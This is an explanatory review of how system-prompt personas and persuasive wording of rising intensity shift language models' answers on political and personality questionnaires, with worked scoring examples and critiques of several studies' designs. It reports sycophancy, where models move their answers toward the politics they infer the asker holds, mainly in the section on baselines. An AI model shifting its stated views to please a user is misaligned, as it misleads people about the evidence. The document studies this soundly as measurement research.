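# Non-monotonic effects of persuasive prompt intensity on language model outputs

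## How prompts move a language model's political answers

A large language model produces text by continuing the text it receives, called the prompt. The prompt affects the political opinions the model expresses. A model that leans a little left when asked a plain question will usually give more conservative answers if the prompt tells it to play a conservative. A more extreme instruction often moves the answers further, but not always. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) found that five of seven commercial models gave less left-wing answers on economics when playing a radical leftist than when playing a milder one.

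This effect is non-monotonic because, past some point, a more intense prompt moves the model's answers less. Intensity is how strongly the prompt argues for a position or instructs the model to take it, ranked on a stated scale such as moderate to radical.

### Prompts, temperature and forced choice

A chat service usually sends its model two kinds of text, a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt is written by the developer or the company that runs the service. It comes before the conversation and sets instructions that apply throughout, such as a role, a tone or an answer format. The user normally never sees it. The user prompt is what the person types. A persona prompt, which usually goes in the system prompt, tells the model to answer as a person with stated beliefs. It can be as short as "You are a committed socialist" or describe in several paragraphs what this person thinks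 about property, tax and work.

The same prompt can produce different answers. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives "agree" a probability of 60%, "strongly agree" 30% and "neutral" 10%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities would be about 78%, 20% and 2%, and close to zero the model would choose "agree" almost every time. Researchers who work at higher temperatures therefore ask each question several times and average the answers.

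The effect of temperature on political scores depends on what one measures. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tried two temperatures on four small open models and found no significant effect on the scores. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured the spread of the scores as well as their average. In their larger models, total uncertainty stayed about the same as the temperature fell, but answers to any one prompt became steadier while small changes to the prompt made a bigger difference. A low-temperature result can therefore look more reliable than it is, because the steadiness applies only to one exact wording.

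Most of the experiments use forced choice, where the model must return one label from a fixed list, such as "agree" or "strongly disagree". This makes answers easy to count and compare, but it removes the hedging and qualification that a model would put into an ordinary reply. When Debevc and colleagues let models write a free answer first and then pick the matching label, the measured political positions changed systematically.

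Sycophancy and guardrails, both products of training, are often used to explain how far a prompt can move a model's answers. Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards the user's view more than the evidence warrants. A guardrail is a tendency to refuse or avoid certain outputs.

### From one statement to a position on an axis

A questionnaire might include the statement "The state should own the railways." A common scoring rule gives "strongly disagree" −2, "disagree" −1, "neutral" 0, "agree" +1 and "strongly agree" +2. Each item also has a weight that sets how much it counts and in which direction. The weight is positive if agreement is the left-wing answer and negative if agreement is the right-wing answer, as with "Business taxes should fall." Disagreeing with a right-wing statement therefore moves the score to the left.

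To get a position, one multiplies each answer by its weight, adds up the products, and compares the total T with the largest total M that any set of answers could reach:

position = 50 × (1 + T / M)

The result runs from 0 (every answer as far right as possible) to 100 (every answer as far left as possible), with 50 in the middle. For example, suppose three items have weights of +10, +5 and −10, and the model answers "agree", "strongly agree" and "disagree". The products are 10, 10 and 10, so T is 30. The largest possible total is 2 × (10 + 5 + 10) = 50. The position is therefore 50 × (1 + 30/50) = 80, which is well to the left.

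Bućan and colleagues use a scale of this kind, with 70 statements from the tradition of 8values, a public online quiz. The quiz has four axes (economics, diplomacy, government and society), and one statement can count on more than one of them. On their economic axis, 100 is the left-wing end. If a model doesn't answer a statement, they drop the statement from both T and M instead of counting it as neutral.

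A position near 50 is ambiguous. In the three-item example, a model could reach 50 by answering "neutral" throughout or by strongly agreeing with both the first and third statements, which shift the score equally in opposite directions. Real models do something like the second. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that apparently moderate overall positions were the net result of strongly partisan positions on particular topics, some left-wing and some right-wing.

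Studies in this literature most often use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements with four answer options and no neutral one. It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian). Its owners do not publish the weights, but Debevc and colleagues recovered them by submitting 372 random answer sheets to the website and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores. They found that 18 statements count toward the economic score, 43 toward the social score, and one toward neither.

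The recovered weights also show that the order of the options alone can make a model look clearly authoritarian. A model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option listed, "strongly disagree", scores about +4.4 on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues cancel out this effect by averaging over several orderings, which studies that present the options in a single order can't do.

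### Baseline and response curve

A model's baseline is its average answer when the prompt contains no persuasion and assigns no ideology. Shifts are measured from this baseline. A response curve plots the shift against prompt intensity, and the puzzle about the radical leftist concerns the shape of this curve.

Two hypothetical models illustrate how answers could change as prompts become more intense. Both start at 60 on the economic axis and receive three left-wing persona prompts of rising intensity.

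| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60 | 60 |
| Mild left | 72 | 76 |
| Strong left | 84 | 88 |
| Radical left | 90 | 81 |

Model A's shifts are 0, 12, 24 and 30 points. Its curve is monotonic because no increase in intensity moves it back towards where it started. A curve that levelled off at 84 would also be monotonic. Model B's shifts are 0, 16, 28 and 21 points. Its curve is non-monotonic because the last step, from the strong prompt to the radical one, loses 7 points. The radical prompt still moves Model B 21 points in the direction it asked for.

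An experiment with a baseline and a single left-wing persona could not have found this pattern. If it had used only the radical prompt, it would have recorded a 21-point shift for Model B and nothing unusual.

### Where models start

Most tested models start out left of centre on economics and libertarian or progressive on social questions. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models with 300 combinations of language, instruction wording, answer format and other details, and most were left-libertarian on average. Bućan and colleagues tested seven commercial models in May 2026, and six started out left of centre on economics and progressive on social questions. The exception, Grok 4.3, scored 45.8 on economics, slightly right of the midpoint.

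Other tests give similar results. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses multi-stage role-play scenarios, seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but the difference from the centre was not statistically significant. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares the votes models predict with the votes real parties cast, and places current models on the left or in the centre.

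Very small models are a special case. The smallest model in the study by Debevc and colleagues, with about one billion parameters, scored close to the centre under every persona. Half of its answers to individual items pointed in the expected direction, as they would if it had chosen at random. Its central position therefore reflects a failure to respond to the content of the statements rather than political moderation.

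The leftward lean is well supported, but a model's exact position is much less certain. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language often moved a coordinate by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale, a modest shift that usually left the order of the personas unchanged. Kamal and colleagues gave their four models the statements in ten different wordings, and on the 8values quiz the wording had a significant effect on every axis for every model. They also found that further training on politically neutral text could shift the scores about as readily as training on political text, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the quizzes measure a settled opinion.

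The asker's identity can matter far more than the language. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With a plain prompt, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. Adding one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican lowered that share to 14–43%, while claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%.

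The plain prompt may not be neutral either. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models what answer the unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel say such reports are weak evidence about what goes on inside a model. Still, it seems safest to treat a baseline as the model's position under one particular plain prompt. Researchers can measure shifts from it as long as everything else in the prompt stays fixed.

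### An experiment on political wording

A prompt can move an answer without assigning a persona or stating anyone's politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models, seven with downloadable weights and three closed commercial ones. They covered ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, but not every topic applies in every country (gun control appears only for the United States), which left 23 pairings of topic and country. They took the baseline questions from the three countries' national election surveys.

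They then varied the prompt by changing politically loaded terms, building a one-sided assumption into the question, or adding a short biography of the user. The change of terms is the most tightly controlled of these. For example, two versions of one item describe the same policy in different terms. In one, the United Kingdom should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". In the other, it should assist "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation".

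Macmillan-Scott and colleagues scored every answer on a five-point stance scale, where 3 is neutral and higher numbers mean more support for the side they had labelled "pro". They measured the effect of the wording as the average stance under the pro-side terms minus the average under the anti-side terms. A model whose answers didn't depend on the terms would score about zero.

In the multiple-choice format, the choice of terms had an effect of +1.01 points (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.21) on the answers of GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. One point is the distance from "neutral" to "agree". In 20.9% of the matched pairs, changing the terms put Luna's two answers on opposite sides of neutral. The other two closed models switched sides in at most 0.9% of pairs.

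There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of one point. First, the terms are not exact synonyms. "Unprovoked" implies a claim about who started the war, and a reader who accepted that claim would have some reason to favour assistance. Part of the shift may therefore be a response to information, though Macmillan-Scott and colleagues count the loaded meaning as part of the signal they wanted to test. Second, the answer format seems to matter. When Luna wrote short free-text replies, which three other models rated for stance, the effect was +0.36, clearly above zero but only about a third as large. Terminology had a larger effect under multiple choice in nine of the ten models. The two formats set somewhat different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to forced choice alone, but it is a reason not to assume that users would see the same shift in conversation as on a questionnaire.

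Compared with the survey baseline, pro-side prompts moved answers by +0.74 points and anti-side prompts by −0.23, averaged over nine models and over changes of both terms and assumptions. Both shifts were in the expected direction. The experiment does not show why the pro-side shift was larger, and it did not include milder and harsher versions of the same wording, which would be needed to draw a response curve.

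## What makes one prompt more intense than another

To draw a response curve, a researcher needs several prompts that push in the same direction with different strength, and a reason for calling one stronger than another. A prompt may count as stronger because it asks for a more extreme position, uses angrier language, expresses more certainty, offers better evidence, or is longer. Prompt intensity is a ranking on one of these properties or a mixture of them, so a response curve is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which properties increase along it.

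### Five ways to strengthen a prompt

The invented prompts below all concern inheritance tax. In each row, one property increases while the others stay as constant as ordinary language allows.

| What rises | Weaker prompt | Stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Extremity of the position | "The state should tax large inheritances at 45%." | "The state should tax large inheritances at 100%." |
| Vehemence of the wording | "The state should tax large inheritances at 45%." | "It is a disgrace that the state does not tax large inheritances at 45%!" |
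| The speaker's certainty | "I suspect the state should tax large inheritances at 45%, but I could be wrong." | "I am completely sure the state should tax large inheritances at 45%." |
| Strength of the evidence | "A 45% tax raises more money. My neighbour read about it." | "A 45% tax raises more money. It did so in nine of the ten countries that tried it." |
| Amount of text | The 45% sentence, once | The 45% sentence, five times |

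These properties often rise together in real speech, but they don't have to. "With some hesitation, I would abolish private property" combines an extreme position with calm wording and little certainty. "Only a coward would oppose a 1% tax rise!" argues vehemently for a very small change. There is no general way to say which of the two is more intense.

The expected effect of a more intense prompt depends on which property is increased. If the prompt assigns a more extreme position, the requested answers lie further from the baseline, and a model that follows the instruction should move further. Angrier wording around the same demand is no reason for a larger shift, since someone who wants a 45% tax can give the same questionnaire answers whether calm or furious. Better evidence justifies a larger shift, but repeating a sentence adds no evidence. A stronger prompt that produces a smaller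 shift is therefore more surprising when the position is more extreme than when only the wording is angrier. For this reason, some experiments increase certainty, social pressure or evidence separately.

Raising one property without changing others is difficult. For example, the harsher terms in the experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also added factual claims.

### Twelve personas and a baseline

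Bućan and colleagues built their intensity scale from 12 personas, plus the baseline. The personas cover four directions (economic left, economic right, social libertarian and social authoritarian), with three levels in each. The economic personas take no side on social questions, and the social personas take none on economics.

The researchers ran all 13 conditions on seven commercial models between 19 and 21 May 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Each model answered the 70 statements ten times in each condition, for a total of 63,700 answers (7 × 13 × 70 × 10). The models answered by forced choice at a sampling temperature of 0.7. When a model returned an invalid label, they sent the same prompt once more.

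Each persona is a 70- to 250-word description that replaces the default system prompt. An instruction about the answer format follows the description. Bućan and colleagues wrote the personas in the second person ("You believe...", "You hold that...") so that the model would answer as the persona instead of describing it.

The level 1 personas use hedged, moderate language. The level 3 personas, such as "The Revolutionary Economic Leftist" and "The Hardline Social Authoritarian", use maximalist language with full ideological commitment. The revolutionary leftist believes that all wealth is structural theft and that collective ownership is the only moral basis for production. The hardline authoritarian, whose description opens with "Order sanctified, control as salvation", sees human nature as dangerous, sinful and weak.

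Level 2 lies between these. Bućan and colleagues use "moderate" for level 1 when they describe the design, but in the results they once call the level 2 leftist "the moderate version". Their finding about the radical leftist compares level 3 with level 2, not level 1.

### What changes from one level to the next

Bućan and colleagues describe the levels as differences in rhetorical register, which suggests that mainly the vehemence rises. But the personas' beliefs change along with the wording. A moderate social democrat would reject the revolutionary leftist's beliefs about wealth and ownership. The personas probably also become more certain, since only the mild ones hedge. If a model's answers become less extreme between levels 2 and 3, the design can't show which of these changes was responsible.

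The change in doctrine raises a further problem because revolutionaries and reformers differ in what they believe, not only in how strongly they believe it. Take an invented statement, "The government should tax the rich more to pay for public services." A reformer would strongly agree. A revolutionary who wants to abolish private wealth might choose "agree", or even "disagree" because the tax leaves the wealth in private hands. The scoring rule would count either answer as less left-wing than the reformer's, so a model could lose points on the economic axis by playing the revolutionary accurately.

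Nobody has shown that this happened, but Bućan and colleagues leave open explanations involving a flaw in the prompt or a limit of the questionnaire. They also published the 12 persona texts, the weight of every statement and all the raw answers, so anyone could check which statements account for the drop and whether a committed revolutionary would plausibly reject them.

A cleaner design would vary doctrine and wording independently by using a leftist reformer and a leftist revolutionary, each written in a calm and a vehement version. If the answers retreated only in the vehement versions, the wording would be the likely cause. If the calm revolutionary produced the same retreat, the doctrine would be the suspected cause.

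Each level also has only one text. The ten repetitions average out the randomness in a model's answers, but they all use the same persona, so any odd phrase in the revolutionary leftist's description appears in all ten. This limits how far the results of a statistical test generalise from that text to other radical leftist prompts.

Finally, the levels are ordered, but the step from level 1 to level 2 may not be the same size as the step from level 2 to level 3. Results for the authoritarian personas weakly suggest that the steps differ. Bućan and colleagues measured how similarly the seven models shifted from statement to statement, using a rank correlation in which 1 means that two models' shifts come in exactly the same order. The average correlation between models was 0.46 at level 1, 0.77 at level 2 and 0.79 at level 3. The level 2 text may already be close to the level 3 text in its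 effect, although correlations also tend to rise more slowly as they approach their maximum.

Not knowing how far apart the levels are in intensity matters a lot when a curve flattens, but much less when it turns down. If a model moves 20 points at level 1, 30 at level 2 and 31 at level 3, the last step may be small only because the level 2 and level 3 prompts barely differ. If it moves 20, 30 and 25 points instead, changing the spacing between levels can't turn the fall from 30 to 25 into a rise. Only a mistake in the order could do that, for example if the level 2 prompt were really more intense than the level 3 prompt.

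### The control for length

The more intense personas are also slightly longer, so Bućan and colleagues tested whether length alone could change the answers. They gave DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 a 228-word persona called "The Reflective Inquirer", which is as long as the level 3 personas but has no ideological content. The model's average position moved 3.94 points from its baseline, measured as distance across the economic and society axes combined. The four level 3 personas moved the same model an average of 37.78 points, nearly ten times as far.

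This is good evidence that length alone doesn't make a system prompt produce large political shifts. It is weaker evidence about the retreat at level 3, because the control compares a neutral text with partisan ones rather than a shorter and a longer version of the same radical persona. DeepSeek was also not one of the five models whose economic answers became less left-wing between levels 2 and 3. A more direct test would cut the revolutionary leftist's description to the length of the level 2 text and give it to a model that did retreat, such as GPT-5 or Kimi K2.

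### Ladders built from degree words

A simpler way to build an intensity scale, used in research on personality, is to keep the description the same and change only words like "a bit" and "extremely". Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did this in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* for the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 and covers 18 models.

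The prompts are built from a psychologist's published list of 70 adjectives in opposite pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative", which was expanded to 104. Each trait has nine levels. For extraversion, the levels run from "extremely introverted" through "very introverted", "introverted" and "a bit introverted" to a midpoint that is neither introverted nor extraverted, then through four matching steps to "extremely extraverted". A prompt applies the same degree word to several adjectives at once, as in "I'm a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent".

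Neighbouring levels of the personality prompts differ much less than those of the political personas. The adjectives stay the same within each half of the scale, and the prompts contain no arguments or doctrine. Level 7 ("extraverted") is shorter than both level 6 ("a bit extraverted") and level 8 ("very extraverted"), so length can't explain a steady rise in the scores.

Serapio-García and colleagues combined the 45 trait levels with 50 short biographies to make 2,250 prompts, then had 12 models complete a 300-item personality questionnaire with each prompt. The models, all old by now, included versions of Flan-PaLM, Llama 2-Chat and GPT-4o. In 11 of the 12, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. For one 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, they plotted the scores at all nine levels, and the scores rose with each trait's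 level.

The size of the effect varied far more between models than the correlations alone would indicate. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the largest possible gap between the lowest and highest levels is 4 points. The largest Flan-PaLM model had an average gap of 3.67, while Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model, had a gap of only 0.78.

A high rank correlation doesn't rule out a downturn at the top of the ladder. With one score per level and no ties, the correlation is

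ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of levels and d is the difference between a level's place in the requested order and its place in the order of the scores. Suppose the scores rise through level 8, but the score at level 9 falls below that at level 7. Levels 7 and 8 are then each one place out and level 9 is two places out, so Σd² is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. With nine levels, ρ is 1 − 36/720 = 0.95. A model whose answers retreated under the most intense prompt could still pass the 0.80 mark easily. The plotted scores are better evidence of a steady rise, but they cover one model.

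The ladder may also make the task easy, because Serapio-García and colleagues took their degree words from the kind of answer scale that questionnaires use. A model can do fairly well by matching "extremely" in the prompt to the outermost answer option. They partly addressed this by having four of the larger models write social media posts under the same prompts and rating the posts with separate software. The degree words affected the posts too, though somewhat less reliably. The average correlation between the requested level and the personality in the posts ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across the models.

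*SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ladder for 16 narrower personality traits, with five levels that each have their own adjectives. For warmth, level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", level 3 is "friendly, attentive, genuinely supportive" and level 5 is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The questions cover five aspects of a trait's strength: how often it appears, how deep it goes, how easily something triggers it, how much effort the person puts into it and how willing they are to act on it. These aspects describe the person the model is playing and are separate from how vehement or certain the prompt is.

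On GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores were well below the baseline at level 1, near it at level 3 and well above it at level 5. "Mildly warm" made the models less warm than they were without any instruction, because it sets a low level of warmth instead of adding a little to the baseline. The same could happen with a moderate political persona if the model's baseline were already more extreme than the persona's position.

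This smooth pattern deserves little weight here for two reasons. Chittem and colleagues tested only levels 1, 3 and 5, and only level 5 was clearly above the baseline, so they could not have detected a drop in the effect between one strong prompt and a stronger one. They also gave the model the requested level as a number from 1 to 5 and asked it to answer on a scale from 1 to 5, so a model could produce a perfect upward line for the requested trait by repeating the number.

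Chittem and colleagues also tried an older method without intensity levels, which inserts a short description of a person who is high in the trait. This often failed, and Claude's score fell for 11 of the 16 traits. Claude's warmth score fell by 2.60 points from a baseline of 4.90, which had left almost no room to rise. They attribute the failures to the method's lack of control over intensity, but they also used a different questionnaire for it, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

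The personality studies show that models can follow graded instructions, at least when the prompt names a point on much the same scale that the questionnaire measures. A radical political persona instead describes a worldview, and the model has to work out how someone with that worldview would respond to 70 separate statements. Even if scores rise steadily with the intensity of personality prompts, they may not do so with political personas.

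### A label or a full description

Political personas also differ in length and detail. A one-line label can assign about the same position as a full description.

Debevc and colleagues compared short labels with longer descriptions of political personas as part of their 300 combinations of prompt details. For each persona, they wrote five labels and five descriptions that set out its economic and social principles. One unusual phrase is less likely to determine the result when there are several wordings of each kind than when there is only one.

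In the larger of the eight open models that Debevc and colleagues tested, the full descriptions usually moved the answers further from the baseline than the labels did, especially towards the ends of the economic axis. In models with fewer than eight billion parameters, the extra detail made no difference. The researchers consider it a natural explanation that small models can't apply a long description to each new statement, but they note that their design can't separate the effect of a model's capacity from the effects of its training or the particular wordings.

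Personas of a single strength can produce very large shifts. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model started at −2.73 on the Political Compass economic axis, where −10 is the left-wing end. It moved to −7.42 with a Marxist persona and to +6.94 with a laissez-faire one. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also found large effects when it added explicit ideological cues to invented personas, and the effects grew with model size across seven models. But its cues differ in direction (right-authoritarian or left-libertarian) and don't form a scale from mild to radical. Experiments like these can't show whether a stronger cue would have a larger effect.

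The comparison of labels and descriptions also helps show whether length explains the retreat. On DeepSeek, 228 words without ideology had little effect, while in the larger Gemma and Qwen models a longer statement of the same ideology had more effect than a short one. If the commercial models respond in the same way, the slightly greater length of the level 3 personas should have pushed their answers further out. Length would then be an unlikely explanation for the retreat, and the doctrine and the wording would be the most likely ones among the things that changed.

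## Measuring a shift: displacement, target-axis movement and proximity

A response curve also needs a measure of the shift. On a questionnaire with several axes, a model's position can change on all of them, even when the prompt concerns only one. Researchers can count all movement, count only movement in the requested direction on the target axis, or measure how far the model still is from the requested extreme. The choice can determine whether a stronger prompt appears to have a smaller effect.

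### Definitions and an example

Let (x₀, y₀) be a model's baseline on the economic and society axes, and (x, y) its position under a persona. Both axes run from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully left-wing on economics and fully progressive on society. For a persona that asks for left-wing economics and takes no side on society, the three measures are:

displacement = √((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²)

target-axis movement = x − x₀

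proximity = 100 − x

For a right-wing persona, target-axis movement is x₀ − x and proximity is x. Target-axis movement is negative if the model moves away from the target. Displacement is never negative, so it is the same for a 20-point move in either direction. Proximity is the remaining distance, so a lower number means the model ended closer to the extreme.

In this invented example, one model receives two left-wing personas:

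| Persona | Position (economic, society) | Target-axis movement | Displacement | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | (60, 70) | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Level 2 left | (93, 74) | 33 | 33.2 | 7 |
| Level 3 left | (90, 86) | 30 | 34.0 | 10 |

Between levels 2 and 3, the model's movement falls from 33 to 30 points on the economic axis, which is the target, and rises from 4 to 16 on the social axis. Target-axis movement therefore shows a reversal, but displacement does not, because it rises from √(33² + 4²) = 33.2 to √(30² + 16²) = 34.0. Bućan and colleagues found this disagreement in Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview, so they count five models that reverse on the economic axis but only three that reverse by displacement.

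Target-axis movement is the better measure of whether a stronger economic instruction moved a model less in the intended direction, because the persona includes no social views. Displacement is more useful for measuring how much a system prompt changes a model's politics overall.

Target-axis movement and proximity always add up to the distance between the baseline and the extreme, which is 40 points here. Both measures therefore give the same ranking of two prompts that push the same model in the same direction. The rankings can differ when the directions or baselines differ.

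None of the three measures shows which answers changed. A fall from 93 to 90 could mean the model switched sides on a few statements, or that it more often chose "agree" instead of "strongly agree". Debevc and colleagues distinguish these cases by counting how many of a model's most likely answers are extreme and how many point in a given direction. When they told the largest Gemma 3 model to play a centrist, the share of extreme answers on economics fell from 61% to 21%, but the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%. The same check on the radical leftist persona would help show whether models reject particular reformist policies or just answer more mildly.

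### Movement the prompt did not ask for

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure requested and unrequested changes separately. They call an error along the requested direction miscalibration and a sideways movement orthogonality:

miscalibration = shortfall or overshoot in the requested direction / distance requested

orthogonality = sideways movement / total distance moved

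In the invented example, the requested move is from (60, 70) to (100, 70), a distance of 40. At level 2, miscalibration is 7/40 = 0.18 and orthogonality is 4/33.2 = 0.12. At level 3, miscalibration rises to 10/40 = 0.25 and orthogonality to 16/34 = 0.47. The level 3 persona does worse on both measures, although its displacement is larger.

Chang and colleagues applied these measures to text rewriting. They gave each model 32 requests for each of 64 source texts, such as making the text slightly longer and much more formal, and used simple rules to score the results on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had the fewest side effects of the models they compared, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. When asked for text that was harder to read, with no instruction about formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. Its median error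 was 0.535 when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when they had to move together. Side effects remained large with more detailed prompts, including those with instructions to change nothing else.

A model can avoid side effects by changing the text very little. Before further training, Llama 3.1 8B copied the source text unchanged in 13.2% of 1,024 test prompts. When Chang and colleagues trained it only to reduce side effects, mean orthogonality fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but mean miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. A model that changed nothing would score 1 on miscalibration, so the trained model was, on average, worse at making the requested change than one that returned the text unchanged.

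Political personas also shift scores on axes they don't target. In a follow-up by Bućan and colleagues, each model's society scores varied by 32 to 62 points across personas that specified only economic and government positions. The models may have learned that certain economic and social views go together. But one statement in this questionnaire can count toward several axes, so some of the movement could come from the scoring.

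Displacement can also hide a failure to follow half of an instruction. Debevc and colleagues gave their models an authoritarian-left persona, which asks for movement on both axes of the Political Compass. Across all models except the smallest, an average of 74% of economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model's economic answers alone could therefore produce a large displacement under this persona.

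### Average displacement across personas

To compare whole models, Bućan and colleagues average displacement over the 12 personas and call the result dispersion:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₂) / 12

Each d is the distance between the model's average position under one persona and its average baseline position. DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 moved least, with a dispersion of 24.04, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (26.49), Grok 4.3 (28.75) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29.17). GPT-5 (31.41), Qwen3.6 Max Preview (33.28) and Kimi K2 (33.32) moved furthest.

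The exact order deserves little weight because the uncertainty intervals of neighbouring models overlap a lot. Bućan and colleagues instead describe a group of three models that move more and a group of four that move less. A rank test comparing the groups gives p = 0.029, which they report as descriptive because they chose the split after seeing the scores. The test adds no information, because comparing the top three models with the bottom four gives the same p-value for any seven different scores. There are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, and 1/35 is about 0.029.

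Dispersion is also a poor tool for finding reversals. If a model's displacement falls by 3 points under one persona and stays the same under the other 11, D falls by only 0.25.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* defines "dispersion" differently, as the average distance of a model's positions from their own centre. If every persona moved a model 20 points in the same direction, its dispersion would be 20 by the definition of Bućan and colleagues and zero by this one, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

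### Why models seem easier to push to the right

Averaged over the seven models, the level 3 personas gave these results:

| Level 3 persona | Mean displacement | Mean proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Social libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

Models look much more responsive to the right-wing economic persona than to the left-wing one when measured by displacement, but they follow the left-wing persona slightly better when measured by proximity. Bućan and colleagues attribute this conflict to most models starting left of centre, which gives them further to go when a prompt sends them to the right.

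The published averages support this explanation on economics. The models ended at 92.15 on average under the left-wing persona and at 11.48 under the right-wing one. A model that starts to the left of the midpoint, 51.8, has to move further to reach the right-wing position. Movement on one axis can't exceed total displacement, so the average economic baseline must be between about 54 and 64. Anywhere in that range, the models covered roughly 80% of the available distance in both directions, which gives little sign that they follow right-wing instructions more readily.

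The social personas fit the explanation less well. The authoritarian persona moved the models further and left them closer to its target. That target is imperfect because the society axis runs from tradition to progress, and the questionnaire has a separate government axis for authority and liberty. But the difference is just as clear on the government axis. The models started at about 56, where 100 is full liberty, and moved 49.9 points towards authority (about 89% of the available distance) or 29.3 towards liberty (about 67%).

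Bućan and colleagues call this a difference in magnitude rather than in compliance, because every persona moved the models in the expected direction. But a baseline of 56 is too close to the centre to produce a gap of this size by itself. The models may follow authoritarian instructions more fully, or the libertarian text may describe a less extreme position than the authoritarian one. The design does not guarantee that "level 3" means the same strength in every direction.

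*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* reports that right-authoritarian cues usually have larger effects than left-libertarian ones. The experiment used 200,000 short invented biographies. Each model answered the Political Compass Test with every biography as written, to give a baseline, and again with "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" added at the start. In Llama 3.1 70B, the right-authoritarian label moved answers 4.67 points to the right and 7.18 towards authoritarianism, while the left-libertarian label moved them 1.02 points to the left and 1.90 towards libertarianism.

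All seven baselines were mostly left-libertarian, so some of this asymmetry must come from the starting point. How much depends on how far the baseline was from the centre. Llama would have covered the same share of the available distance in both directions if its baseline were about −6.4 on the economic axis and −5.8 on the social axis, on scales that end at −10. If it started closer to the centre, the baseline explains only part of the asymmetry.

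A model's baseline can't explain a shift in the wrong direction. Under the left-libertarian label, three of the four small models moved right on economics. Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.83 points right, compared with 1.59 points under the right-authoritarian label. One possible cause is the word "libertarian", which in American usage often refers to supporters of free markets. The experiment didn't test this, but a version that replaced the word with a description of the intended views could.

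### Adjusting for room to move

A baseline close to one extreme limits how far a prompt can push a model towards that extreme. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, distinguish this limit from a model's resistance to moving when it does have room. They gave six models lists of principles, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", and then asked whether the model would say various other statements about the same trait. They measured the effect with a steerability index:

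index = (W(baseline, extreme) − W(steered, extreme)) / W(one extreme, the other extreme)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. The index uses it because each model's behaviour is described by a distribution rather than a single score. For single scores, W is the ordinary distance between them, and the index becomes target-axis movement divided by the length of the scale. In the invented example, the index is 0.33 at level 2 and 0.30 at level 3.

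The index is signed, so it shows when a prompt moves a model the wrong way. It doesn't fully adjust for the baseline, though, because Miehling and colleagues divide by the whole scale rather than the distance left to its end. A model that starts at 90 can't score above 0.10 towards 100. Dividing by the remaining distance would give 33/40 = 0.83 and 30/40 = 0.75 in the example. That version is fairer to models with off-centre baselines, but it becomes unstable near the end of the scale. For a model that starts at 98, a chance one-point movement would count as half the remaining distance.

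With one principle in the prompt, the average index for Llama 3 8B was 0.22 when steering towards more of a trait and 0.56 when steering towards less of it. Some baselines were already almost at one end of the scale, as with Phi-3 Mini on openness. Miehling and colleagues also raised the number of principles, which lengthens the prompt but doesn't necessarily make the position more extreme. The curves generally rose and then flattened, but some turned down, most clearly for Phi-3 Medium. Miehling and colleagues suggest that a defence against long lists of manipulative examples might cause this, but they didn't test it.

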